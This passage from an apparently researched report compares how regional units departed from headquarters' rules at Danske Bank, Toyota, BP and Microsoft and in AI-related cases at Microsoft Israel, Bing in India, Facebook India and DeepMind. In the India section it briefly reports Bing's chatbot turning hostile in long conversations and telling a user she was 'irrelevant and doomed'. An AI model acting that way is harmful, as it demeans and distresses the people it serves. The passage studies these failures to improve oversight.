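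Headquarters also interpreted ambiguous facts generously. In March 2010 the executive board discussed why the Estonian branch accounted for about 30 per cent of the suspicious activity reports that banks filed in Estonia. One person attributed this to Danske having higher standards than its competitors. That could have been true, but an unusually suspicious set of customers would have produced the same figure. An AI developer with many reported breaches in one country would likewise have to decide whether they reflected stricter reporting or more actual breaches.

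Bruun & Hjejle declined to call its investigation impartial because it advised Danske on other matters. It also said it knew more about events at headquarters than in the branch. It concluded that the board, its chairman and the chief executive had not breached their legal duties to the bank. The Danish FSA's *Comments on Danske Bank's investigation* records a separate decision from May 2018. In that decision, the regulator gave Danske eight orders and eight reprimands and found shortcomings in all three lines of defence at the branch. Bruun & Hjejle reached a similar conclusion about the branch and added that the lines had also failed at headquarters.

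Estonia's financial regulator was the most persistent critic. It informed the Danish authorities of its findings in 2007, 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014, according to Eesti Pank's *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia*. Danske closed the portfolio at the end of 2015 because of pressure from the regulator and the loss of the last bank willing to clear the branch's dollar payments. A regional unit's local regulator can therefore be headquarters' best source of information, if headquarters hears from the regulator directly and not only through the unit.

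An AI developer could easily repeat the 2008 decision. For example, it might buy a laboratory abroad that has its own computing cluster, and postpone connecting the cluster to the company's central access logs because the work would take engineers six months. Headquarters would then rely mainly on the laboratory's director for information about her own compliance.

### Toyota's recalls

Danske's headquarters left too much to its branch, but the Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel's *A Road Forward* (2011) concludes that Toyota had centralised too much. Toyota asked the panel, seven outsiders led by a former US transportation secretary, to examine its practices after it recalled more than 10 million vehicles in 2009 and 2010 to fix safety defects. The recalls followed reports that some cars accelerated when the driver did not intend it. In some cars a loose floor mat could trap the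 accelerator pedal, and in others the pedal could stick.

Toyota's head office in Japan controlled decisions on recalls, design and communications. Its North American sales, engineering and manufacturing divisions each reported separately to Japan, with no chief executive over all of them. Much of the information about accidents came from American customers, who complained to dealers, to Toyota's telephone lines and to the US road safety regulator. That information had to pass through separate channels to reach the people in Japan who could order a recall. The panel found that this structure hindered the sharing of information and delayed the response.

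Toyota also reacted to complaints from outsiders with some scepticism and defensiveness. Any worker in its factories who spots a fault can pull a cord to stop the assembly line, but customers and regulators had nothing comparable. The panel thought that Toyota should have investigated their complaints as thoroughly as faults on the line.

In 2003 Toyota found in its own tests that a missing clip on the Sienna minivan could let a piece of trim trap the accelerator. It began inspecting every new vehicle for the clip and changed the design that June. It did not announce a fix for the minivans already built until January 2009, after the US regulator had opened an inquiry into a Sienna. The fix covered the 26,501 vehicles made in the months before the design change.

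In August 2009 a Lexus with the wrong floor mat crashed in California, killing a highway patrol officer and members of his family. Toyota recalled about 3.8 million vehicles that November, but told owners that no defect existed if the mat was compatible and secured. The regulator called this "inaccurate and misleading". In December its officials travelled to Japan to explain Toyota's duties under American law, presumably because the people who made the decisions were there.

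Toyota's North American operations were therefore largely unheard. The panel's evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against Danske, because the panel was advising Toyota and did not investigate any particular recall. It is also unclear whether Americans with more authority would have acted much sooner. The US regulator opened eight investigations between July 2003 and April 2009, and only two led to recalls. Later tests by the regulator and NASA found no electronic fault that could have caused the acceleration.

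The panel recommended a single chief executive for North America and a chief safety officer in each market, who would report local problems to a senior safety executive. Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, said the company had already taken steps to give its North American operations more autonomy (Toyota, 2011).

Danske's branch already had too much autonomy, so giving it more would have been a poor remedy. Toyota's regional staff, by contrast, needed more power to stop something dangerous. The two cases are easier to reconcile if headquarters considers the power to stop a dangerous activity separately from the power to continue one, which Danske's branch needed less of. This is a further reason to let a regional office adopt stricter rules immediately but require it to ask headquarters before loosening one.

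### What inquiries cannot count

Investigators know the outcome, which makes early warnings look clearer than they were. In 2002 the US regulator received 29 complaints about speed control in the new Toyota Camry, compared with four about the previous year's model. The 29 complaints amounted to about 18 for every 100,000 cars insured for a year, while owners of the new model made 8,463 insurance claims for crash damage on the same measure. An engineer who saw both rates in 2002 could reasonably have thought the problem was small.

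It is harder to argue that the danger at Danske was clear only in hindsight, because regulators described it plainly at the time. Even so, Bruun & Hjejle's investigators had more than eight million emails and other items to search, and exported about 3,700 of them. They knew what to look for, whereas a manager in 2010 would have received the important messages among thousands of others.

The selection of cases is a more serious problem. Inquiries like the one led by a former Secretary of State are set up only after a refinery explodes. Suppose that 5 refineries out of 100 explode and that all 5 had overdue inspections. If 15 of the other 95 also had overdue inspections, a quarter of the refineries with overdue inspections exploded and none of the rest did, which would be strong evidence that inspections matter. If 90 of the other 95 had them, only about 5 per cent of the refineries with overdue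 inspections exploded, and the 5 refineries without them are too few to compare. In both cases, inquiries into the five explosions would find overdue inspections at all five refineries.

The three inquiries therefore cannot show how often units depart from central rules without harm, how often a departure prevents an accident, or whether weak oversight usually ends in disaster. Danske's Latvian and Lithuanian operations also stayed off the group's computer systems. Comparing them with Estonia might separate the effect of the computer systems from that of Estonia's unusual customers, but the law firm investigated only the Estonian branch.

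The Baker Panel came closest to avoiding this problem, because it examined the four refineries that had not suffered the Texas City explosion. It found similar weaknesses at all of them, which implies that a refinery can neglect its standards for years without a catastrophe. At Toledo, the panel found too little trust between managers and workers, and the refinery later had a fatal fire while BP and Husky jointly owned it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) discusses that fire alongside the Texas City disaster. One later fire does not prove that the panel's measure of culture predicts accidents, but it is a reason not to treat a lack of accidents as evidence of safety.

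An AI developer investigating a leak of model weights from one laboratory could copy the panel's method with modest effort by running the same checks on two or three laboratories that have reported no incidents. If those laboratories had the same faults, the developer would have to look for some other difference to explain the leak, and would still need to fix the faults at all of them.

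## Official findings on Microsoft's subsidiaries in Russia and Hungary

Few public inquiries into how subsidiaries treat headquarters' rules concern companies that make AI. Microsoft, which now builds and sells AI, is an exception. American authorities have published detailed findings on how its subsidiaries in Russia and Hungary treated its rules on sanctions and bribery. Those rules did not concern AI, but the subsidiaries were country sales units, the same kind that sell AI products abroad, and headquarters relied on them for much of what it knew about customers. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the findings.

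### Sales to sanctioned customers

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces American sanctions and publishes a list of people and organisations that American companies must not deal with. OFAC (2023) found 1,339 apparent violations by Microsoft and its Irish and Russian subsidiaries between July 2012 and April 2019, involving sales and services worth about $12.1 million. All but 87 came under the sanctions on Russia and occupied parts of Ukraine, and the rest concerned Cuba, Iran and Syria.

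In a typical Russian sale, Microsoft's Russian office found the customer and negotiated a bulk agreement. An independent reseller then settled the final price with the customer, and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary billed the reseller. In some sales programmes, the resellers never gave Microsoft complete or accurate information about who would use the software, and Microsoft did not get it any other way.

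Some Russian staff took advantage of this. OFAC concluded that they appeared to have deliberately hidden customers' identities from other Microsoft companies. In one instance they arranged orders for a customer that Microsoft's screening had already rejected. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, described similar conduct in *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023). On seven occasions in 2016 and 2017, Russian staff caused another Microsoft subsidiary to supply two restricted organisations, one of which builds warships for the Russian navy. Microsoft admitted the conduct the bureau described, in which staff bypassed company policy by concealment.

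Even an honest Russian office would have sold to some sanctioned customers, because Microsoft's central controls were also weak. Its screening did not recognise sanctioned parties' names in Cyrillic or Chinese, although many customers in Russia and China gave their details in those scripts. It also missed common variations of names, as well as unlisted companies owned by sanctioned parties. Microsoft sometimes held a customer's name, address and tax number in separate databases without combining them, and was sometimes slow to recheck existing customers when the sanctions list changed.

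In October 2017 a Reuters report, carried by Interaksyon as *Despite sanctions, Russian organizations acquire Microsoft software* (2017), used Russia's public procurement database to identify some purchases by organisations under sanctions. The violations OFAC counted continued for another eighteen months.

OFAC saw no evidence that managers in the United States knew about the sales at the time, but it judged that Microsoft had shown "reckless disregard" for the sanctions and had reason to know what was happening. Microsoft discovered the sales in a review it had started itself and reported them. It examined thousands of past transactions and hired more than twenty Russian-speaking lawyers to read the correspondence. A spokesperson attributed the violations to "screening failures and infractions of a few employees", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft to Pay $3.3 Million to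 Settle Export Controls, Sanctions Violations* (2023). Both causes contributed, but their relative importance is unknown because OFAC did not publish how many violations involved concealment.

Microsoft paid OFAC $2.98 million. The law allowed a penalty of up to about $404.6 million, but OFAC considered the case non-egregious and gave the company credit for reporting it, cooperating and improving its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed a further $624,013, less a credit of $276,382 for the OFAC settlement. The combined penalty of $3.3 million was a little over a quarter of the value of the sales.

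### Discounts that never reached the customer

The Hungarian case concerned a rule on discounts. Microsoft wanted its prices to be fairly consistent, so sales staff needed approval from a team called the Business Desk to offer more than a small discount. Managers in Redmond, Washington, ran the team, which had employees around the world. Microsoft intended the discounts to lower the final customer's price. In Hungary the customers included government agencies, which bought through resellers that bid for each contract.

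In an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2019), Microsoft Hungary admitted that a senior executive and other employees had lied to the Business Desk from 2013 to June 2015 by claiming that government customers needed discounts. The resellers did not pass on the full discounts, and the difference helped to pay for bribes.

| | First agency, 2013 | Second agency, 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
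| Desktop licences | 4,400 | 10,000 |
| Reason the office gave for a discount | The agency's limited budget | Competition and a customer sensitive to price |
| Discount that the Business Desk approved | 22.55 per cent, then about 2 points more | About 31.5 per cent in total |
| Price that the agency paid | €2.36 million | €3.76 million |
| Amount left between Microsoft's price and the agency's | About €792,000 | About €1.56 million |

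In May 2013 the Hungarian office asked the Business Desk for a 44 per cent discount on the first sale. The reviewers refused, partly because the reseller's margin looked high. The next day the office restructured the deal, asked for 22.55 per cent and got it. On 17 June the agency accepted a price of €2.36 million. Two days later a Hungarian manager told the reviewers that the price had to be cut further to fit the agency's budget, and they approved the cut.

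The reviewers had the right suspicion but no independent way to follow it up. If they refused a figure, the same people supplied the next one. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Business Desk had formal authority over discounts, but the Hungarian office had most of the real authority. A senior executive in Budapest also backed the requests, which would normally reassure a reviewer. *Hungary Subsidiary Of Microsoft Corporation Agrees To Pay $8.7 Million Criminal Fine* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) quotes an FBI official as saying the scheme "permeated the layers of oversight". Extra layers of approval add little if they all rely on the same false account.

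Time pressure helped the office, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. The last two requests both arrived in the second half of June, and one mentioned the chance to close the sale within the financial year. The reviewers approved the final discount for the second agency on condition that the office closed the deal by the end of June. A reseller placed its order on 28 June, about two months before the agency publicly invited bids. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary received the order, so anyone who had compared the order's date with the public announcement would have seen that the reseller was buying software for a contract the agency had not yet awarded.

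The Justice Department found that Microsoft had not exercised "meaningful oversight" to ensure that discounts reached customers. It did not regard this as a crime by the parent company, but considered it when deciding to pursue a criminal settlement with the subsidiary.

Microsoft Hungary agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $8.75 million. Unlike Microsoft in the Russian case, it got no credit for reporting itself because it had not done so promptly. The subsidiary's cooperation and corrective measures earned a 25 per cent reduction from the bottom of the usual penalty range, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hungary Subsidiary of Microsoft Corporation Agrees to Pay $8.7 Million*. Microsoft also agreed to hand over $13.8 million in profits, plus $2.8 million in interest, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the U.S. financial markets regulator.

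The SEC (2019) also found that Microsoft's vendors and resellers in Saudi Arabia and Thailand kept slush funds that paid for improper travel and gifts for officials and for employees of private customers. It found that the Turkish subsidiary gave an excessive discount to an unauthorised third party, and that Microsoft had no record of any services in return. Microsoft neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, so they are weaker evidence than the facts that its Hungarian subsidiary admitted. They do suggest that the weakness extended beyond Hungary, since in all four countries the money passed through outside companies whose accounts headquarters could not easily see.

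In *Microsoft President Brad Smith email to employees*, Smith (2019) told staff that the settlement resulted from "misdeeds by only a few people" in one of more than 120 countries where Microsoft did business. That may well be accurate, but it is not very reassuring, because a few people were enough to cause the misconduct when they controlled what the reviewers knew.

### How Microsoft changed its controls

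Several of the changes Microsoft made after the Hungarian case gave it information from outside the local sales team. In public-sector sales, it required resellers to pass on discounts and told the government customer what discount it had granted. It also barred resellers from ordering licences from Microsoft Hungary before they had received the customer's purchase order, which would have stopped the early order in 2014. According to Smith, Microsoft also used machine learning to flag risky deals in 57 countries for a team to examine. Microsoft dismissed four Hungarian employees and dropped four resellers.

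Telling the customer about the discount is an easy and sensible check, but it fails if the official who receives the notice is also taking the bribe, because nobody who would object learns about the discount. A notice to the agency's own auditors would be harder to suppress.

An independent body certified that the Hungarian subsidiary's anti-bribery programme met ISO 37001, an international standard, which is some evidence that the programme was in place. The Justice Department decided that Microsoft did not need an outside monitor and instead required yearly reports for three years. Those reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot use them to judge how well the new controls worked.

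In Russia, Microsoft required a team called the High Risk Deal Desk to approve service contracts before anyone signed them. The team reviewed the final customer, the structure of the deal and any sanctions that applied. Microsoft also cut the number of Russian resellers and vetted those that remained. Its new screening system checked customers continuously instead of only when they bought something, and its investigators could work in sixteen foreign languages. These changes addressed the failures at headquarters as well as the concealment in Russia, which punishing Russian staff more heavily would not have done on its own.

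OFAC also credited Microsoft with adopting the three lines model for trade compliance. Compliance staff test the sales teams' work every quarter and report to senior management, and auditors report to the company's leadership and board. On paper, neither group depends on a country manager for its position.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of violations before and after these repairs, and the Russian office can no longer provide one. Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022, and Leave Russia's *Clean Break*, which tracks companies' withdrawals from the country, reports that Microsoft's main Russian subsidiary intended to file for bankruptcy.

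### Why the offices broke the rules

Both cases fit the compliance condition, although neither set of documents records what the staff earned from the sales.

In Russia, the chance of detection was probably decisive. Sales worth $12.1 million went to more than 100 sanctioned organisations as well as other prohibited users, so the average for each organisation was below $121,000. Suppose a salesperson earned 5 per cent of that, or about $6,000, and losing her job would cost her $50,000. She would do better to refuse the customer if she put the chance of detection above about 12 per cent. Microsoft's screening missed Cyrillic names and resellers often concealed the buyer, so she could easily have thought the chance was lower.

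The penalties on the company would hardly have affected a local manager's decision. In the Hungarian case, Microsoft's settlement payments came to about $25.3 million, well above its $14.6 million profit from the corrupt deals, which should have made headquarters care about bribery. But the agreement allowed Microsoft to reimburse its subsidiary, so the office's share of the loss, s, could have been close to zero. Even without reimbursement, Microsoft owned all of the subsidiary, and the managers would not have paid with their own money. They personally risked dismissal, which came after the scheme had been running for some time.

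Microsoft's repairs raised d much more than they lowered C, the cost of complying. Neither the Justice Department nor OFAC listed a cut in sales targets or commission among the repairs. The agreement with the Justice Department required Microsoft to give suitable incentives for compliance but let the company decide what they were. If refusing a customer still cost a salesperson as much as before, her behaviour would change only if the new controls kept working.

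Legitimacy theory offers a plausible second explanation for Russia. Staff there faced conflicting pressures from American sanctions and a host government whose own institutions were among the customers, an acute case of institutional duality. Some may have seen the sanctions as a foreign political measure that they need not obey. The published findings do not establish their motives, so it is unclear whether money or loyalty mattered more. This explanation is much weaker for Hungary. Some dismissed employees sued Microsoft and some resellers complained to regulators, but Smith wrote that local courts and regulators supported the company. The host country's institutions and headquarters seem to have agreed about the conduct, so the scheme looks more like an ordinary agency problem.

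### From sanctions lists to AI safety policies

A sanctions list is easier to apply than most AI safety policies because it names the forbidden customers, yet Microsoft still failed to recognise many of them. A ban on using AI for persecution depends on what a customer intends, which no list records. Discounts are also easier to check than safety, because an investigator can compare the price Microsoft charged with the price an agency paid. An AI developer that copied Microsoft's compliance changes would know more about who its customers are, but not necessarily what they plan to do.

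The Russian case also shows the risk of relying too much on a developer's own server records. American servers handled many of sanctioned customers' activations and downloads, so Microsoft had records of some prohibited services as it supplied them. It did not link those records to the customers' identities in time. Logs of AI use would be equally unhelpful if an account carried only a reseller's name.

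The cases cannot show whether offices willing to break rules backed by American law would be even readier to break voluntary safety policies. They might be, because breaking the law is more dangerous for the company. However, staff may find a safety review easier to accept than a foreign sanction, and an office that launches a product early has much less to hide than one that pays bribes.

Like the inquiries into BP, Danske Bank and Toyota, these cases cannot show how common such conduct is, because the authorities published no totals for the subsidiaries' sales or discount requests. The conduct ended by 2019, and none of it concerned pre-release reviews, capability thresholds or access to model weights. Reports about Microsoft Israel are closer to AI policy because they concern what a customer did with the company's technology after the sale.

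## Reported cases involving AI safety and use policies

American authorities could demand Microsoft's internal documents about Russia and Hungary, but outsiders studying how regional units treat AI policies mostly have to rely on journalists, whose accounts draw on unnamed employees, leaked papers and short company statements. In four cases the reporting is detailed enough to ask whether the departure from a central rule began in the region or at headquarters. Two involve Microsoft, one involves Meta (then called Facebook) in India, and one involves Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

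### Microsoft Israel and the phone recordings

Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, which rents storage, computing power and AI models to customers. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote in September 2025 that Microsoft had applied two principles in every country for more than two decades: protecting privacy and preventing the mass surveillance of citizens (quoted in Globes, *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, 2026). The second principle closely resembles the hypothetical surveillance ban in the earlier chapters on legitimacy and control.

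A month before Smith wrote this, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. According to a summary of the newspaper's findings in Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel* (2026), the system collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank and kept them on servers mainly in the Netherlands and Ireland. The Guardian also reported that the system helped the army prepare air strikes.

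Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli army's use of its technology after an earlier Guardian report. That review found no evidence that the army had broken Azure's terms of service or used the technology to harm people in Gaza, according to Globes' *Microsoft president* (2025). The new report led senior people at Microsoft to suspect that some employees in Israel had concealed what they knew about Unit 8200 when the reviewers questioned them. The company ordered a second review under the Washington law firm Covington & Burling, and in September 2025 it ended its agreement with the unit.

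The first review is weak evidence that anybody complied, because a cloud company normally promises not to read what its customers store, and its reviewers therefore depend heavily on the people who manage the account. Microsoft's discount reviewers had depended on the Hungarian sales office in the same way.

The inquiry continued after the agreement ended. In the spring of 2026 a team from Microsoft's global management went to Israel to examine the sales department that dealt with the Defence Ministry. Globes reported that the team questioned Microsoft Israel's general manager, Alon Haimovich, over a claim that the Israeli management had not been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. In May Microsoft announced that he would leave after four years in the job, but it had not chosen a successor. Several managers in the Israeli office's governance department had also left.

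Those last departures matter for internal control because governance staff would normally belong to the second line. They may have known about the recordings and kept quiet, or the sales team may have shown them nothing. The reports don't establish which is true, or whether the governance staff answered to Haimovich.

If the Guardian is right, however, the local office did not start the arrangement. The newspaper reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, agreed to it in 2021 at a meeting at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. Nadella allegedly promised the unit access to a separate area within Azure. Haimovich was general manager for four years, so he appears to have taken over in about 2022, after the reported agreement.

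Whether headquarters broke its own principle depends on what Nadella knew about the data. Microsoft learned in 2021 that Unit 8200 meant to move 70 per cent of its data to Azure, but Globes found it unclear whether this could have included the recordings. If Unit 8200 told headquarters only that it had a great deal of sensitive material, headquarters approved a storage contract, and any breach happened later, where the Israeli office was best placed to see it. If headquarters knew that the material consisted of intercepted calls, it was already breaking its principle when it approved the contract. Israeli staff who kept quiet would then have been protecting a deal their chief executive had made, and a country manager could reasonably doubt that anybody at headquarters wanted to hear more about it.

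Even if the account more favorable to headquarters is accurate, someone there should have asked what the data were, because signals intelligence units intercept communications.

The secrecy of the project made such questions less likely. According to the Guardian, Microsoft engineers were asked not to refer to Unit 8200 by name. An auditor who searched the company's records for the unit would have had the same problem as the screening software in the Russian case, which often had a reseller's name instead of the customer's.

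The Israeli office also had strong commercial reasons to keep its customer happy. Microsoft had lost Nimbus, Israel's large government cloud contract, to Amazon and Google in 2021. People in the industry told Globes that Microsoft appointed Haimovich, who had a reputation for selling to the government, partly to keep and expand its remaining government business. The Defence Ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and the ministry's computing units had already moved much of their work to Amazon and Google. In the compliance condition, C was large for the office and probably growing.

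L, the company's own loss, grew even faster. Protesters occupied Smith's office in August 2025. A group of 60 investors asked for a report on human rights violations involving Microsoft's products, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund planned to vote on a similar proposal. The company also feared lawsuits and fines in Europe, where the servers stood. Most of this loss fell on headquarters, so Redmond had more reason to enforce the same principle in 2025 than in 2021. That pattern fits control theory well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that headquarters did not know about the recordings until the Guardian described them.

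Legitimacy theory suggests that employees may also have had a motive unrelated to sales. The army said its relations with companies rest on agreements drawn up and audited according to law. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute told Globes that the big cloud companies were becoming "de facto regulators of countries". An Israeli employee who agreed with her might have thought that Microsoft's headquarters had no right to judge the army, and in wartime might have felt that reporting Unit 8200 was close to informing on it. This would be an acute form of institutional duality, but neither newspaper quotes any employee about motives.

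Reports conflict on what happened to the office afterwards. Globes reported on 11 May 2026 that Microsoft had moved oversight of the office from its regional management in Dubai to Microsoft France until a new manager arrived. Ynetnews reported the same day that company sources denied this. Microsoft declined to respond to the Globes report and referred to its announcement of Haimovich's departure, so the transfer remains unconfirmed. Supervision from France would help only if the managers there could see how customers used Azure, not just the office's sales.

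The end of the agreement with Unit 8200 is the best-established part of the case, because Microsoft announced it. The claim that local staff withheld information comes from unnamed people, one of whom Globes describes only as a source in the software market. Neither newspaper reports Haimovich's side of the story. Microsoft chose and paid for its own reviews, and its chief executive reportedly made the original agreement, which would give headquarters an interest in finding that the subsidiary hid the facts. The suspicion may still be true, but this potential conflict of interest is a reason to publish the findings.

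The accusations concern only Microsoft's sales office in Israel. The company also has a development centre there, where about 30 product groups work, but nothing in the reports suggests that the centre's engineers withheld anything from the reviewers.

### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft's other case concerns a testing rule that the company described in its response to the British government before the 2023 AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes dated from 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably includes building it into a product such as Microsoft's Bing search engine. Microsoft gave GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, as an example of a model that had gone through this process.

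Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot in February 2023, and users soon found that it could turn hostile in long conversations. Microsoft had already tested it in India, where it told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed", according to a post on a Microsoft forum that Semafor found. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates public testing with similar problems to November 2022. Neither account shows which model produced the replies, and Microsoft has changed its answer to that question.

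| When | Who | What ran in India |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | Microsoft, to Semafor | A chat feature "based on earlier models", in testing since late 2020 |
| June 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher | A version of Bing that some OpenAI staff believed contained the unreleased GPT-4 |
| June 2024 | Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman | Neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model |
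| Later | Microsoft, as Madhyamam reports | GPT-4 |

Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald republished, that he had been told Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval before the test. He added that the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. Shaw replied that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved it.

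The confirmation is harder to date. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* puts it after 7 April 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But Madhyamam is a regional Indian outlet reporting at second hand, and the New York Times appears to have reported as early as June 2024, soon after its original article, that Microsoft had withdrawn the denial. The earlier date is more likely to be right, in which case the New Yorker would have repeated an admission almost two years old.

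The conflicting statements may describe different periods of the same trial. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a chat feature that began in late 2020 must have started with a different model. Microsoft could have added GPT-4 to a test that was already running. A review process triggered by product launches can easily miss this kind of change, because no new product appears to have launched.

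Whether a small trial counted as a release is also debatable. Microsoft's engineers may have seen it as an experiment that would supply evidence for a later review. The distinction made little difference to the people using the model, because they did not know they were testing an unreleased one, and advance review is meant to find a model's faults before the public does.

Altman did not tell OpenAI's board of directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. A New Yorker passage reproduced in *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how the director Tasha McCauley found out. As she was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton,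 then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter was more or less ignored.

It is less certain what OpenAI's managers knew at the time. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leaders did not hear about it when it happened. Both could be true if Microsoft proposed a test, was advised against it and went ahead without telling OpenAI. The outlet may also have conflated two events. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, describes a warning about adding a chatbot based on GPT-4 to Bing. That warning may have concerned the worldwide launch rather than the test.

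Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's headquarters was itself lax about safety reviews. Hagey's excerpt describes Altman telling the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. In 2024 she said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (Fortune, 2024). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by a safety board.

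Murati testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, had brought against OpenAI, and her evidence did not concern India. In the same trial, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra. Both women had opposed Altman or worked closely with him through a bitter dispute, so their accounts are not neutral. Their accounts are first-hand, however, while Kokotajlo's claim about the test repeated what others had told him. He had shown some commitment to speaking out by refusing to sign an agreement that protected equity worth about $1.7 million.

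The reports do not name anyone in India who made a decision about the test. The executive who discussed it publicly was Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services. He wrote that the chatbot had been running in several markets for a year without complaints, and later accepted that his team had missed some complaints, according to Semafor. His remark suggests that the team that owned the product chose India as one of several test markets. Microsoft has engineers in India who may have worked on Bing, but that would not show that they had the authority to start the test.

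On present evidence, India was the test market, and the departure from policy began with whoever at Microsoft put the model into Bing, not with the company's Indian office. From OpenAI's side, a partner bypassed a joint rule. The safety board could approve or refuse the release, but Microsoft operated the search engine and evidently had a working copy of the model, so it could proceed without the board's answer. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority over the release and Microsoft had real authority.

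The one way India could have changed the outcome was by providing warnings. Months before the wider launch, users posted on Microsoft's own forum about the chatbot's behaviour, and one wrote that the company should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what product the user was talking about. A local employee who knew about the trial and could contact the Bing team directly could have passed on the complaints in an afternoon. Toyota's American customers had faced a similar obstacle, though their complaints reached people who knew which car they meant.

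### A policy executive in Delhi

The clearest report of a regional executive resisting a central rule concerns Facebook's handling of hate speech in India. In August 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees who enforced Facebook's content rules had concluded that T. Raja Singh, a state legislator from the governing party, the BJP, had broken them with posts against Muslims. They thought he should lose his accounts under the company's policy on dangerous individuals. Ankhi Das, Facebook's senior public policy executive in India, opposed applying the rules to him and to at least three other Hindu nationalist individuals or groups. According to the newspaper, she told staff that punishing politicians from the governing party would damage the company's business in the country.

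Facebook spokesman Andy Stone acknowledged that Das had raised concerns about the political consequences, but said her opposition was not the only reason Singh had kept his accounts. The company banned Singh that September, and Das left in October.

The rule is not an AI safety policy, but an AI developer's use restrictions work in a similar way. Headquarters writes a general rule, and somebody has to decide whether a powerful customer or politician in a particular country has broken it. The case is closer to decoupling than to bypassing or adaptation, and both the region and headquarters took part. As far as the reports show, Das did not bypass anything. She argued her case to colleagues, and people with the power to overrule her did not do so for some time. It was not quite adaptation because the written rule stayed the same, and users and the public did not know what headquarters knew.

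Das's job helps to explain how this could happen. She lobbied the Indian government for Facebook and also advised on how to enforce rules against the government's politicians. Few people at headquarters could judge the likely political reaction as well as she could, but nobody had a stronger professional interest in avoiding one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on dividing tasks between jobs suggests giving the two duties to different people. An AI developer could repeat the mistake without noticing. OpenAI's managing director in India already has to court customers and regulators, so he would be in much the same position as Das if headquarters asked him whether a minister's chatbot broke the company's usage policies.

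The sourcing is better than in the Israeli case on one point, because the company confirmed that its local executive had objected on political grounds and disputed only how much her objection influenced the decision. The newspaper's account of what she told staff comes from current and former employees. There is no public account of who made the final decision on Singh's accounts between April and August, or how.

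### Google DeepMind's staff and military customers

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a promise that their technology would not be used for military or surveillance purposes. In 2018 Google published company-wide principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Staff at DeepMind's London laboratory later tried to hold Google to a stricter limit than it was applying.

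Time magazine reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the laboratory, had signed a letter that May. They were worried about reports that Google sold cloud services and AI to armed forces, including Israel's through the Nimbus contract. They asked the laboratory's leaders to investigate, to cut off any military users and to set up a body to prevent such use in future. Google said Nimbus was not meant for highly sensitive or classified military work connected with weapons or intelligence.

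In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Two months later the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of this change and the company's work with Israel.

In this case, a number of regional staff seem to have internalised a rule that headquarters then dropped, whereas headquarters usually worries that regional staff care too little about a rule. For a company, this is a drawback of Ouchi's clan control, because people recruited for their values may keep those values when the strategy changes. It may also be the best argument, from the public's point of view, for hiring such people, since managers can drop a rule that only they support by revising a web page.

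DeepMind's staff could not turn their view into a local policy, though. A country office can withdraw a dangerous feature in its own territory, but DeepMind builds models that Google Cloud sells worldwide. A stricter rule in London would not have affected an army's contract unless the laboratory could withhold the models. Its employees could refuse particular work, resign or organise. In Oliver's classification, the letter and the union campaign count as manipulation, meaning an attempt to change the rule itself.

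The campaign also does not show that the London unit as a whole wanted stricter limits. Most of its staff did not sign the letter, and some who did may have worked elsewhere. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, co-wrote the blog post that explained Google's new principles, so a survey that asked only him about military work would have recorded agreement with headquarters.

### Where the departures began

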